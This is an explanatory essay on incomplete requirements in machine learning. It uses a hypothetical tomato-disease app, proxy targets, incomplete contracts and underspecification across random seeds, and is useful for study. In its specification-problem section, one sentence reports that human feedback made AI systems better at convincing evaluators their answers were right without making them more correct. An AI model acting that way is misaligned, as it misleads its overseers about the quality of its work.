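# Building machine learning systems when the client's requirements are incomplete

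## From a client's request to a trained model

Machine learning is a way of making software in which people supply examples and a computer searches for a rule that fits them. Often a client commissions the system and judges the result, while someone else builds it. Clients seldom state everything they want, but the search produces a rule anyway. Two fields study the problems this causes. Requirements engineering is the branch of software engineering that finds out what a system has to achieve, and AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

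A hypothetical tomato grower loses part of every crop to disease, so she asks a contractor for a phone app that "finds sick plants". To build it, he will make many choices, most of which she will never hear about.

### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

A requirement is a condition that the app must meet in use for a stakeholder to be satisfied, whether or not anyone has stated it. Stakeholders are all the people whose interests the app affects, including the grower, the pickers who will carry the phone, and the neighbour whose plants could catch the same blight. The specification is what the contractor writes down or encodes in documents, labels, tests or code. An unstated requirement is one that is missing from the specification.

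The distinction between requirements and specifications follows a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo list for students, summarizes the paper's definitions. A requirement expresses what the customer would like the machine to make true of the world, and a specification is something engineers can implement directly. Domain assumptions come between the two and describe how the world is with or without the machine. Zave has since written of the paper that the environment "is the only thing" for requirements.

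Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, give the relation in its usual notation:

D, S ⊨ R

If the domain assumptions D hold and the machine meets its specification S, then the requirement R must hold too. That guarantee is lost when an assumption is false, as in the 1993 landing of Lufthansa Flight 2904 in Warsaw, which the textbook chapter *Gathering Requirements* recounts. The requirement was sound: the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing, must never engage in the air. Software cannot directly observe whether a plane is in the air, so the engineers relied on sensors and assumed that a plane on the ground would have at least 6.3 tons on each landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. In rain and strong wind, neither condition held for several seconds after touchdown. The software blocked the reversers as specified, and the plane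 overran the runway.

For the tomatoes, R might be that the grower learns of an infected plant early enough to remove it. S is much narrower, roughly that the app displays "sick" for photos resembling ones somebody marked as sick. D must include the other conditions needed for S to achieve R, which the grower and the contractor never discussed. An infection must leave marks that a camera can record before the disease spreads, the greenhouse photos must look like the ones the contractor collected, and somebody must walk the rows with the phone.

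### From the goal to the labelled photos

The grower wants to lose fewer tomatoes. *From Business Problems to AI Solutions* (2026) defines a business problem as a measurable gap between a current and a target figure, along with the surrounding decisions and constraints. She gave the contractor neither figure. She had not made the first decision, which was how much crop the app would have to save to be worth its price.

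Next the contractor needs a task, meaning a kind of question that a model can answer. He decides that the model will take a photo of a single leaf and predict whether the plant is sick. He could have chosen to rank rows by risk or to forecast next week's outbreaks. In *Building machine learning products*, Jordan considers a similar request for an app that helps people find "photos of interest", and concludes that the request is too vague to specify a training objective. The choice of task also determines which population the model covers. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts which pupils will fail to graduate, for which someone must decide whether to cover 7th, 9th or 11th graders. The grower never decided whether her app should cover seedlings or only fruiting plants.

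The contractor needs a target, the exact quantity to predict, so he has to define "sick" as something a person can record. Late blight surely counts. A shortage of nitrogen is less clear, because it also yellows the leaves but does not spread to neighbouring plants. The contractor picks six diseases without the grower's input, mainly because he can get pictures of them.

Real projects drift in the same way. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) draw on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team and follow one of its projects, for a company they call CarCorp. CarCorp sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and a manager there wanted to "improve the quality" of these leads. Staff first took quality to mean that a particular dealer would finance the person. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit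 scores. Different suppliers provided these as overlapping ranges, so the team reduced the question to whether a score was above or below 500. Passi and Barocas call the result a "chain of proxies". For leads close to the threshold, the models did slightly better than a coin flip at best, and the company halted the project. When a business analyst later explained the failure, he talked about the difficulty of separating low credit scores and no longer mentioned the original request to improve lead quality.

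Once the target is set, the contractor collects 4,000 leaf photos and has someone label each with the answer the model should give. A plant pathologist with a laboratory test can label a leaf as infected before symptoms are visible, but a student with a field guide can only mark visible spots. The contractor hires the student. In practice, "sick" now means "looks sick to a student", a definition that the grower, who wanted early warning, did not choose.

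### Loss and training

The model is a formula with a large number of adjustable values. It takes in a photo and returns a probability that the plant is sick. Training changes those values step by step so that the model's predictions move closer to the labels. The contractor needs a loss function to measure the mismatch between prediction and label as a number. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. This loss is close to zero when that probability is close to 1, and it rises steeply as the probability approaches 0.

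Suppose there are four photos, two with the label "sick" and two with the label "healthy". Model A gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on three of them, at a loss of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 each. On one of the sick plants it gives the correct label only 0.2, at a loss of −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.609. Its average loss is

(3 × 0.105 + 1.609) / 4 ≈ 0.48

Model B has the same probabilities, except that its one bad answer is for a healthy plant. Its average loss is also 0.48. Model A missed an infection and model B raised a false alarm, but the loss function penalizes both errors equally.

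They may be very different to the grower. A missed plant can infect a whole row, while a false alarm means only a short walk. If she thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the contractor can multiply the loss on every photo of a sick plant by ten. Model A's average loss then rises to about 4.34 and model B's to about 0.96, and training will favour models like B. But he needs to know her number to do this, and he never asked. By leaving the weights equal, he decided for her that the two errors are equally bad.

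The average loss is a proxy objective, the measurable quantity that training improves in place of what the client wants. Training improves even this quantity imperfectly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes three sources of error that remain however well people write the objective: the model can represent only some of the possible rules, the examples are finite, and the search stops before it reaches the best setting.

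After several training runs, the contractor must pick one model to ship. A large model makes fewer mistakes on his photos but needs an internet connection, while a small one runs on the phone. He picks the large one, which won't work in the greenhouses because they have no signal. The grower would have told him at once that the model had to work offline if the subject had come up.

### The held-out test and the greenhouse

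Before training, the contractor set aside 800 of his 4,000 photos. Testing a model on photos that come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training is called a held-out test. It helps catch a model that has only memorised its examples. The chosen model gets 90% of the 800 right, and the contractor reports this to the grower as good news.

She also never decided whether 90% is good enough, and clients often cannot. In *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026) studied a system that sorts citizens' proposals by theme on Brazil's national participation platform. One participant had expected "a high hit rate" but admitted that nobody had defined what it would be. Another observed that presenting the F1 score, a standard summary of a classifier's errors, was not enough for stakeholders to understand the result.

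The test labels can also have the same errors as the training labels. If the student mistook mite damage for blight in the training photos, he made the same mistake in the 800 test photos, and the model is marked correct when it repeats his mistake. Passi and Barocas note that when training and test data carry the same labelling errors, there is no way to know when the model is wrong. The score measures how well the model predicts the label, which may not match the plant's actual condition.

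Half of the contractor's photos showed sick plants because he went looking for them, but the proportion in the greenhouse is probably much lower. Suppose that 20 of the grower's 1,000 plants are infected, and that the model is right 90% of the time on sick and healthy plants alike. It flags 18 of the infected plants and misses 2, but it also flags 98 of the 980 healthy ones. The grower gets 116 alerts, and fewer than one in six is real, even though the model is still 90% accurate. A model that always answered "healthy" would be 98% accurate but useless, because it would miss every infected plant. Neither the grower nor the contractor has considered how many false alerts she will walk over to check before she stops opening the app. *Gathering Requirements* describes the same risk for a smartwatch that detects falls in elderly people. After a series of false alarms, wearers may leave the watch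 off in certain situations, such as gardening.

The grower is invented, but it is not unusual for a client to leave requirements unstated. Ferreira and colleagues reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria for the Brazilian system from 43 project documents. The team had written down only 38 of them, or 40%, and none of the 17 criteria for what would make the project worthwhile. The percentage will not carry over to other projects, because it comes from a single project on which the first author worked as an engineer. But the initial request, "Classify the proposals by theme", had about as little detail as the grower's. It left open what a theme was, whose vocabulary to use, how good the sorting had to be and who would judge it.

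### Rules that people write and rules that a search finds

Requirements for ordinary software can be incomplete too, as the Warsaw crash shows, but a programmer tends to find the gaps while writing the code. If the contractor had written the app by hand, he would have typed rules about the colour and size of spots, and sooner or later he would have had to write one for mite damage. A careful programmer would then call the client. Even if he guessed instead, his guess would be a line of code that somebody else could read and dispute.

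Andrej Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* describes an alternative to writing a program by hand. People state a goal for the program's behaviour, such as agreement with a set of examples, and write a rough skeleton. An automatic search then fills in the rest, often millions of numbers. The dataset replaces source code as the place where people define the desired behaviour. Karpathy is enthusiastic, with some reason, since for many problems it is far easier to collect examples than to write the program. Recognising a diseased leaf is plausibly one of them. He also concedes that such programs can "silently fail", for instance by adopting biases in their training data. The contractor's model returns a probability of mite damage whether or not anybody decided what the answer should be, and the code contains no record of the omission.

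For learned systems, including newer ones, much of the specification consists of examples. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) reports that teams building on large language models increasingly encode requirements as reference datasets, scoring rubrics and thresholds, which they run as tests throughout the system's life. Examples specify behaviour well only in the situations they cover. Bennaceur and colleagues tested an automatic braking system in a driving simulator, varying pedestrians, clothing and weather, and found cases where the car failed to brake properly. Some of these involved children, who look small to the camera. The requirement "avoid collisions with pedestrians" covers children, but the learned detector did not reliably meet it.

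### The specification problem

Alignment researchers care about this gap between what people ask of a system and what they want from it, which they call the specification problem, because it reappears at larger scale in systems with far broader tasks than spotting blight. In CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a 2021 brief for policymakers, Rudner and Toner compare it to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for, and to the economist's principal–agent problem, in which the person who takes on a job understands it differently from the person who assigned it, or has different incentives. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) attribute the problem to the difference between the specification a designer intended and the one the designer implemented. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) explains that an objective that covers one task and ignores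 the rest of the environment implicitly expresses indifference to whatever it leaves out, so omissions matter even when everything else works. Broad goals make this worse because there is no laboratory test for "helpful" as there is for blight, so developers rely on people's judgments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which such feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

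*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an incomplete specification is not unsafe in itself, and that the danger depends on the task, the environment and the actions available to the system. The grower's app only displays alerts, so a false alarm just sends her on an unnecessary walk. If she later connects the same model to an automatic sprayer, each false alarm will put fungicide on a healthy plant.

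## Why requirements stay incomplete

The contractor could have learned in one phone call that the grower's app had to work offline. More calls would not have filled other gaps, because the grower had no answer to give. Requirements go missing for different reasons, and a remedy that works for one kind of gap is often useless for another.

### Six kinds of missing requirement

Offline use was an omitted condition. The grower knew about it and could have described it, but nobody raised the subject. A direct question exposes this kind of gap because the client can answer quickly and confidently, but thinking of the question is hard. Vogelsang and Borg (2019), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, quote a data scientist saying that tools can reduce discrimination by a model, but only if somebody first names the attributes to protect. An employer who assumes that software won't reject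 applicants over their religion may never mention religion.

When a client uses a vague term, her words fit several different conditions. The contractor could check "sick" by asking the grower and her foreman each to decide which of the same twenty photos it applies to. If they disagree about the yellow leaves, the word is too vague to build a system on. At CarCorp, the seller of car-loan leads that Passi and Barocas studied, everybody wanted better "quality", but some staff judged a lead by the person's salary and others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock.

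Tacit knowledge is what the client can recognise but not explain. The grower can glance at a drooping plant and tell thirst from disease, but when the contractor asks how, she can only say that the diseased one "looks wrong". To test whether her standard is consistent, he could ask her to sort the same photos twice, a week apart, and then ask a newcomer to sort them using rules she has written down. If her two sortings match and the newcomer's differs, she knows more than she wrote down. Even for stop signs, Berry observes in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, nobody has a usable specification that picks out all the images containing one and no others, although people do this easily.

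Some goals are clear but impossible to measure. The grower wants the app to save tomatoes that she would otherwise have lost. Nobody can observe what the same greenhouse would have lost in the same season without the app, so at best she can compare it with other greenhouses. To recognise such a goal, the contractor can take one finished case and ask whether anyone could determine the true value, given enough time and money. Passi and Barocas give the example of an employer who wants personable sales staff, cannot measure that, and settles for predicted sales figures.

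Stakeholders can also conflict. The pickers want few alerts, while the neighbour wants somebody to check every plant that might have blight. Both requirements are clear, but no app fully satisfies both. It helps to interview stakeholders separately, then look for a concrete outcome that one would accept and another would reject. Passi and Barocas discuss financial-aid leveraging in college admissions. A university splits a $20,000 scholarship that would have covered a needy student into four discounts for wealthier students who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and gains $240,000 over four years. A model that predicts more accurately who will respond to a discount helps the university and hurts the needy applicant, and wording the goal more clearly would not change that.

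Finally, the client may not have formed a preference yet. The grower has never received a false alert from an app, so she doesn't know how many she would put up with. If she gives one number before a trial and a very different one after it, the first was a guess. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a review of 163 papers, describes gathering experts' knowledge as a progressive task because people's understanding of a domain keeps changing. Better questions at the outset cannot uncover a preference that the client will form only after seeing results, which is one reason builders revise requirements during the work.

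A single gap can belong to several of these kinds. "Sick" was vague, and narrowing it to "infected" leaves the contractor with a condition that often isn't visible in a photo.

### How a goal becomes an available number

Builders rarely abandon a goal they can't measure. They substitute something they can measure, and it gradually replaces the original goal. Passi and Barocas could observe this because one of them worked from June to November 2017 as a data scientist on the team that served CarCorp. That author conducted more than 50 interviews and took over 400 pages of notes.

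CarCorp's team ended up predicting whether a person's credit score was above 500, instead of whether a dealer would finance the person, because dealers had little reason to share their decisions. The team couldn't get exact credit scores either. The Fair Credit Reporting Act required each person's consent, and people had no reason to give it to CarCorp, which did not make the loans. The team could get only approximate score ranges from other suppliers, for about a tenth of the leads. It chose the threshold based on market analysis and word of mouth, which suggested that a higher score greatly improved a person's chances of getting financed.

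Each substitution had a sensible reason, and nobody decided to give up on quality. Passi and Barocas conclude that the team negotiated its goal as it went, rather than translating a fixed goal into a technical problem, and that the available data influenced the outcome as much as the manager's wishes did. The people asking for loans had no part in the negotiation, and none of the reported definitions of quality refers to whether a loan would be good for the borrower. Passi and Barocas chose this project because its negotiations were unusually visible, so it may not be typical, although they saw similar dynamics in the team's other projects.

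The failure of CarCorp's substitute was easy to see because the models could barely predict it. A substitute that a model predicts well can do more damage. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. This substitute seems reasonable because sick people's care tends to cost more.

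Cost also depends on how much care people receive. Of two equally ill patients, one who sees specialists regularly might cost $9,000 a year, while one who cannot easily get to a clinic might cost $4,000. A perfect prediction of cost would rank the first patient far above the second. Obermeyer and colleagues found that less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. A held-out test could not have revealed the problem, because the algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with separate evidence of health, such as patients' chronic conditions.

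Developers can check a proposed target before training. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* recommends testing it for predictive validity, meaning whether it predicts other outcomes related to the goal. In health care, the check must also cover each group of patients separately. Cost tracks illness across the whole population, so it would probably have passed an overall check.

### What practitioners report

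Individual cases cannot show how common these problems are. The largest direct evidence comes from Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*. They surveyed people who build systems with machine learning between January and April 2022 and analysed 188 complete responses from 25 countries. Of the 171 people who answered a question about the most difficult parts of defining requirements, these shares chose each activity:

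| Activity | Share who found it among the most difficult |
|---|---|
| Managing customer expectations | 67% |
| Aligning requirements with data | 57% |
| Resolving conflicts | 39% |
| Managing changing requirements | 36% |
| Selecting metrics | 34% |
| Eliciting and analysing requirements | 29% |

When Alves and colleagues surveyed builders of machine learning systems, eliciting requirements, the activity that would uncover omitted conditions, ranked last in difficulty. It may be easier than the other activities, or the builders may underrate it because people seldom notice the questions they fail to ask. Their written answers fit the second explanation. When asked about the main problems in understanding a client's needs, they often mentioned unclear goals, trouble understanding the business, and clients or experts who were unavailable.

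Some of the gaps may also arise because the people who gather requirements often don't specialize in it. Survey respondents most often named project leaders (56%) and data scientists (55%) as handling requirements, and only 11% named requirements engineers. Almost 17% said their projects did not document requirements at all.

Alves and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals less than half a percentage point wide, which is too narrow for these percentages. With 171 answers, chance alone could move a figure such as 67% by about seven points in either direction, even in a random sample. Theirs was not random, since they recruited through partner companies and social media, and most answers came from Europe and South America. The top two difficulties probably rank where the survey puts them, but the middle three could be in a different order.

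Vogelsang and Borg interviewed four data scientists for about an hour each, two from research and two from industry. One said that "customers don't understand the performance measures", which makes it hard for a client to object to a badly chosen one. Another, who worked in finance, often restricted models so that people could follow their decisions. His customers usually preferred these models even though their predictions were worse, so a contractor who judged models only by their held-out score would have picked the wrong one for them.

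In the same interviews, a data scientist described a conflict between machine learning and European data protection law, which requires a person's explicit consent to particular uses of their data. He might need 20 of 100 available attributes but could not know which 20 before training. If he asked for consent to use all 100, the legal department would later object that he had collected 80 that he never used.

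It is less certain whether machine learning makes incomplete requirements worse. *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026) cites a study that combined 14 interviews with a survey of 342 people in 26 countries and found systematic differences between machine learning and traditional development, including in requirements work. Alves and colleagues also found different practices but judged the underlying problems comparable to those of conventional software. All this evidence comes from builders. They complain that clients are disengaged, but clients might say that nobody explained the choices in words they could follow.

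### Requirements as an incomplete contract

More skilled interviewers would close some of these gaps. In 2018, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield used the economics of contracts to argue that others will always remain.

No contract between people covers every case, partly because the parties cannot foresee everything that might happen. Every extra clause also takes time to negotiate, and most would concern events that never occur. Some important matters, such as how carefully a person works, are so hard for a court to verify that a clause about them would be nearly worthless. Sensible people may therefore leave a contract incomplete on purpose.

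The second premise is that people fill the gaps from outside the contract. Suppose the grower hires a picker to clear row 6 by noon, and a tray of seedlings is in his way. He moves the tray instead of trampling it, although their agreement does not mention seedlings. A court would probably expect reasonable care from him anyway. Local growers have customs about how pickers treat plants, and he knows most people would think badly of him for crushing them. Lawyers call a contract's unstated obligations "implied terms". Legal scholars had urged economists to take these legal and social expectations seriously, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield made the same case to AI researchers.

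They argue that the objective designers give a machine will be incomplete for the same reasons as the contract. Designers cannot foresee every situation, adding terms takes effort, and some of the things they care about are hard to measure.

The last premise is that the machine lacks the picker's outside knowledge by default. If a robot learns to clear rows quickly and its objective has no term for seedlings, crushing them does not lower its score. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that longer objectives will not solve the problem. They propose research into AI that can, like the picker, connect an incomplete instruction to the law, customs and norms around it.

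One limit of the comparison is that economists mostly study agents with their own interests, such as a worker who would rather rest, while a leaf classifier has none. The argument still holds because it depends only on the missing knowledge. A more serious limit is that the outside structure has gaps even among people. The contractor followed a custom of his trade when he reported held-out accuracy, but the grower, whose trade has no such custom, misunderstood what the number meant.

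Law is the most explicit of these gap-fillers, but someone still has to turn it into requirements. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) reports interviews with ten experts, mostly based in Germany, and a subsequent survey of practitioners about the EU AI Act. One topic was whether organisations have a process for updating their requirements when regulation changes. A finished model can't learn about a new rule from a colleague, as a picker can, so someone has to change the model or the system around it.

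### How far language models change the argument

The last premise is no longer true as a general statement about AI. It was easy to accept in 2018, because a system that had learned only from leaf photos or the score of a game had no access to human customs. Large language models learn from large amounts of text, including laws, manuals, complaints and advice about how to behave at work. If the grower asks one to plan the clearing of row 6 and mentions the tray, the plan will very probably include moving the tray.

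It remains true of many systems that people commission. The tomato classifier outputs a probability of disease, and nothing in its training connects that number to the customs of greenhouses. Language models have a narrower version of the problem. They can learn from text about people in general that workers should not crush seedlings, but not that this grower's greenhouses have no signal or that her neighbour lost a whole crop last year. General knowledge also does not settle a conflict between the pickers and the neighbour, since there are respectable norms on both sides. And a model may describe a norm correctly when asked but still violate it while pursuing a task.

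Organisations that deploy AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks with software tools, write standing instructions about what the agent should and should not do. *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts* (2026) treats these instructions as a new kind of requirements document and argues that current practice falls well short of sound specification. It proposes automatic checks for missing parts, such as a definition of success, a list of out-of-scope behaviours, or a requirement that the agent verify its work.

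Such checks only match patterns in the text, so they take little compute but can find only a few of the six kinds of gap. A program can detect that the grower's instructions have no list of forbidden actions, but if she has a list and forgot to put the seedlings on it, the program will find nothing wrong.

### Whether examples can serve as the specification

If clients can recognise what they cannot describe, builders could collect judgments instead of descriptions. For tasks that need human intelligence, Berry proposes accepting what people do in practice as correct, while trying to avoid their biases. The specification then consists of measures of how well the system imitates people, acceptable values for those measures, and the facts about its use that explain why those values are acceptable. For a system that learns, it also includes the training data.

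He illustrates this with 1,000 images, of which 200 contain a stop sign. A system returns 400 images, and 190 of them show one. Its recall, the share of stop-sign images that it found, is 190/200 = 95%. Its precision, the share of returned images that are correct, is 190/400 = 47.5%. Whether these scores are good enough depends on how the system is used. If the purpose is to collect training images, the low precision is tolerable because people can check 400 images much faster than 1,000. In a self-driving car, nobody has time to check, and each false detection could cause a sudden stop and a rear-end collision.

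Berry suggests human performance as the standard for an acceptable score. This standard is stricter than it appears in his example. If people would find about 99% of the stop signs, as he guesses, a system with 95% recall fails even at collecting images, unless he accepts a lower standard for that job.

Christian Kästner, a software engineering researcher, describes machine learning as a form of requirements engineering. According to Berry, Kästner regards preparing training data as requirements work, and checking with the customer that the data produce the right behaviour as validation. Berry and Kästner therefore both count the data as part of the specification. They disagree about whether data and scores are enough, or whether someone must also write down what the data should contain and what the model must never do.

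*Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) argues for writing requirements down and gives an example from the early Covid-19 pandemic. Developers trained models to distinguish chest scans of Covid patients from those of a control group, but the control scans came from children, so the models learned to separate adults from children. The models met the specification implied by the dataset but were useless. A doctor could have prevented this by writing one sentence, before any scans were collected, requiring patients of similar ages in both groups.

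Records of human behaviour can mislead in the same way. One of Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees described models that seemed to perform well in development but were useless in operation. The client had also used the training data to monitor the employees who entered it. The employees had entered whatever satisfied the incentive system, and the models had learned from those decisions.

A project at the software company SAP used logged corrections as a specification, in place of written rules. Retailers' employees correct faulty sales records by hand, and SAP's software logs every change. Rahman, Rivera and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Software Engineering in Practice*, treated these changes as labels. If an operator had replaced the code for a payment type, they took the old code to be wrong and the new one to be right. The model's first suggestion matched the recorded correction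 in 76% of cases, and its top five suggestions included it in 93%. But Rahman and colleagues also mention that manual corrections can introduce new errors, which these scores cannot reveal because they measure only agreement with the recorded corrections.

Written requirements can also be incomplete. *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems* (Yamani, AlAmoudi and colleagues, 2025) cites Amazon's recruiting system, for which protecting the applicants' gender was not enough. The models picked up patterns in women's writing style, which the requirement did not cover, and still penalised female candidates. The paper lists 14 properties that people should check before using a dataset, such as whether it represents the right population and whether its use is legal. The list is part of a method for non-experts, which the paper tries on two illustrative examples.

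Heyn, Mao and colleagues, in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, suggest a way to catch such indirect routes, though it is still an untested idea. Experts would map which things cause which others, then derive data requirements from the map. For the Covid scans, such a map would have shown that patients' ages affected the images and differed between the two groups.

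Neither side's method works for every kind of gap. Berry's proposal works best for tacit knowledge, where people judge reliably but explain their judgments poorly. It is less useful when human performance is the wrong standard. The grower wanted to learn of infections before anyone could see them, which a system that perfectly imitated a student with a field guide could not do. Conditions that people can state, such as offline use or matching ages, should be written down, because a sentence takes less work to produce than thousands of examples and is easier to dispute. The builders of the stop-sign system need both methods, because a system that misses 1% of signs at random can have the same recall as one that misses every sign partly covered by snow, and both would meet Berry's thresholds equally well.

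## Different models that pass the same test

Training a stop-sign detector twice with the same procedure and the same photos can produce one detector that misses signs at random and another that misses snowy signs. Which one the client gets may depend on a detail nobody chose deliberately, such as the random numbers used to start training.

### The black cloth

Suppose the student who labelled the tomato contractor's 4,000 photos also took them. He photographed every diseased leaf on black cloth. By the time he got to the healthy leaves, the black cloth was dirty, so he used a grey one. At least two rules fit these photos. A lesion rule labels a leaf "sick" if it has spots, while a cloth rule labels it "sick" if the background is black.

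| Leaf | Cloth | Does the student have such photos? | Lesion rule | Cloth rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | Black | Yes | Sick | Sick |
| Healthy | Grey | Yes | Healthy | Healthy |
| Diseased | Grey | No | Sick | Healthy |
| Healthy | Black | No | Healthy | Sick |

Both rules classify all 4,000 photos correctly, including the 800 that the contractor held out, because those came from the same table. He would need photos of the two missing combinations to tell the rules apart, and another 40,000 photos taken the same way would not help. The greenhouse has no cloth, so the cloth rule's answers there would depend on whether dark soil or pale plastic was behind the leaf.

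The unstated requirement is that the background must not affect the answer. The grower would agree with it at once, but she would be unlikely to mention it, because nobody she has sent to look for sick plants has judged them by what was behind them.

More than two rules fit the photos. One labels a leaf sick only if it has spots and the cloth is black, and another does so if either is true. The photos lack two of the four combinations of spots and cloth, and a rule can label each missing one either way, so 2 × 2 = 4 rules fit. A photo of a diseased leaf on grey cloth would rule out two of them, and the contractor would need a photo of a healthy leaf on black cloth to decide between the other two. If the student had switched cameras along with the cloth, six of the eight combinations of spots, cloth and camera would be missing, and 2⁶ = 64 rules would fit.

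### Predictive risk and the set F*

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, defined this situation in general terms. Let P be the source of the training examples, here the student's table. The predictive risk of a model f is the average loss it would have on an endless supply of new examples from P:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], for (X, Y) drawn from P

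The risk of a model f is its expected loss, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where X is a photo, Y is its correct label, and ℓ is the loss function. A held-out test estimates this risk. Let F be the set of all models that the contractor's formula can produce with different values of its adjustable numbers, and let F* be the models in F whose risk is nearly as low as possible. A pipeline, meaning the whole procedure that turns data into a finished model, is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*.

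This does no harm if all the models in F* behave alike in use. If they behave differently, a pipeline that compares models only by their risk provides no basis for choosing among them. F* may well contain the lesion rule, but the contractor can still end up with the cloth rule.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) defines the set of "nearly equal" models as every model whose risk is at most some small number ε. In the earlier example, one of Models A and B missed an infection and the other raised a false alarm, but both had an average loss of 0.48. If those averages held for all new photos, both models would belong to the set for ε = 0.5.

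Statisticians call such a collection a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. A related term, predictive multiplicity, describes near-optimal models that give conflicting answers on ordinary test examples, as models A and B do. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) distinguishes both ideas from underspecification, which it uses to describe how models differ on data from outside the source. The lesion and cloth rules never conflict on the student's photos, so a contractor who looked only for predictive multiplicity would find nothing wrong.

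Teney and colleagues also propose a measure. They take the largest group of models that fit the training and validation data but almost always disagree outside the source, and divide its volume by the volume of all the models the formula could become. This ratio is hard to calculate for a large network, so they suggest instead counting how many such models one can actually train. They left it to later work to check whether this count is reliable.

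Even a small model can be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues show this with a textbook model of an epidemic that has only two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and we can estimate only that difference from the case counts. The rate is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 and D = 10, but also if β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both settings fit the early counts equally well, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second predicts less than 5%. In simulations where the textbook model was exactly right, the forecast still depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started.

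### When the best score requires the wrong pattern

A model can also learn the wrong rule because that rule scores best on the test. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and give the example of a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they considered cancerous, sometimes using information that the photo did not contain, so a model that ignored the ink would have made more mistakes on the test images. In a clinic, the classifier is supposed to help with the diagnosis, so it would have to work before anyone has drawn on the skin.

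The cloth can cause the same problem. Suppose a pathologist's laboratory test had supplied the labels, and 200 of the 2,000 infected leaves had no visible spots yet. The lesion rule would get those 200 wrong and score 95%, while the cloth rule would still score 100%. A pipeline that searches for the best score would then favor the cloth rule.

When the failure is structural, the contractor has to collect different data or accept a lower held-out score to get a model that works in the greenhouse. When the pipeline is only underspecified, F* already contains a model that meets the extra requirement, so adding that requirement should not lower the score.

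To find out which problem he has, the contractor can train the model several times and compare the results on photos from the greenhouse. If the models have equal held-out scores but behave differently on those photos, the pipeline is underspecified. If they all make the same mistakes, he still can't be sure the failure is structural. The colour of a cloth is much easier to learn than the look of a lesion, so every run may produce a model that relies on the colour, even though a lesion rule would have scored just as well.

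### Changing only the random seed

The adjustable values in a neural network start out random. A number called the seed, which engineers usually pick arbitrarily, determines these starting values and other chance events in training. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same pipelines repeatedly, in most cases changing only the seed. They confirmed that the resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores, then compared them on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal whether a model meets a particular requirement.

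For image recognition, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photos. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from another 300 million images. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies on several tests, along with the standard deviation in percentage points, which measures how much the copies differed.

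| Test images | ResNet-50 average | Spread | BiT average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photos | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated photos | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Photos with altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Photos with altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much in accuracy on pixelated photos as on ordinary ones. A client could not have used the ordinary test to pick a copy that handles pixelation well, because the two scores had no clear relationship. But even the best copy did badly on pixelated photos. Accuracy fell by 56 points on average, and the choice of seed changed that drop by only a few points. The larger network was much more robust, but its copies still varied.

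The seed mattered more in an experiment with BERT, an early language model. The researchers trained five copies from scratch and adapted each one 20 times to score how similar two sentences are in meaning, which produced 100 versions. Agreement with people's scores was between 0.87 and 0.90 for every version. The stress test compared how similar each version rated "a doctor is walking" to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The researchers then calculated how closely the gap between the two ratings followed the real share of women in each profession. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and was only weakly related to accuracy. If somebody had measured it, a client who cared about stereotypes could have chosen a version with a weaker correlation and lost little or no accuracy.

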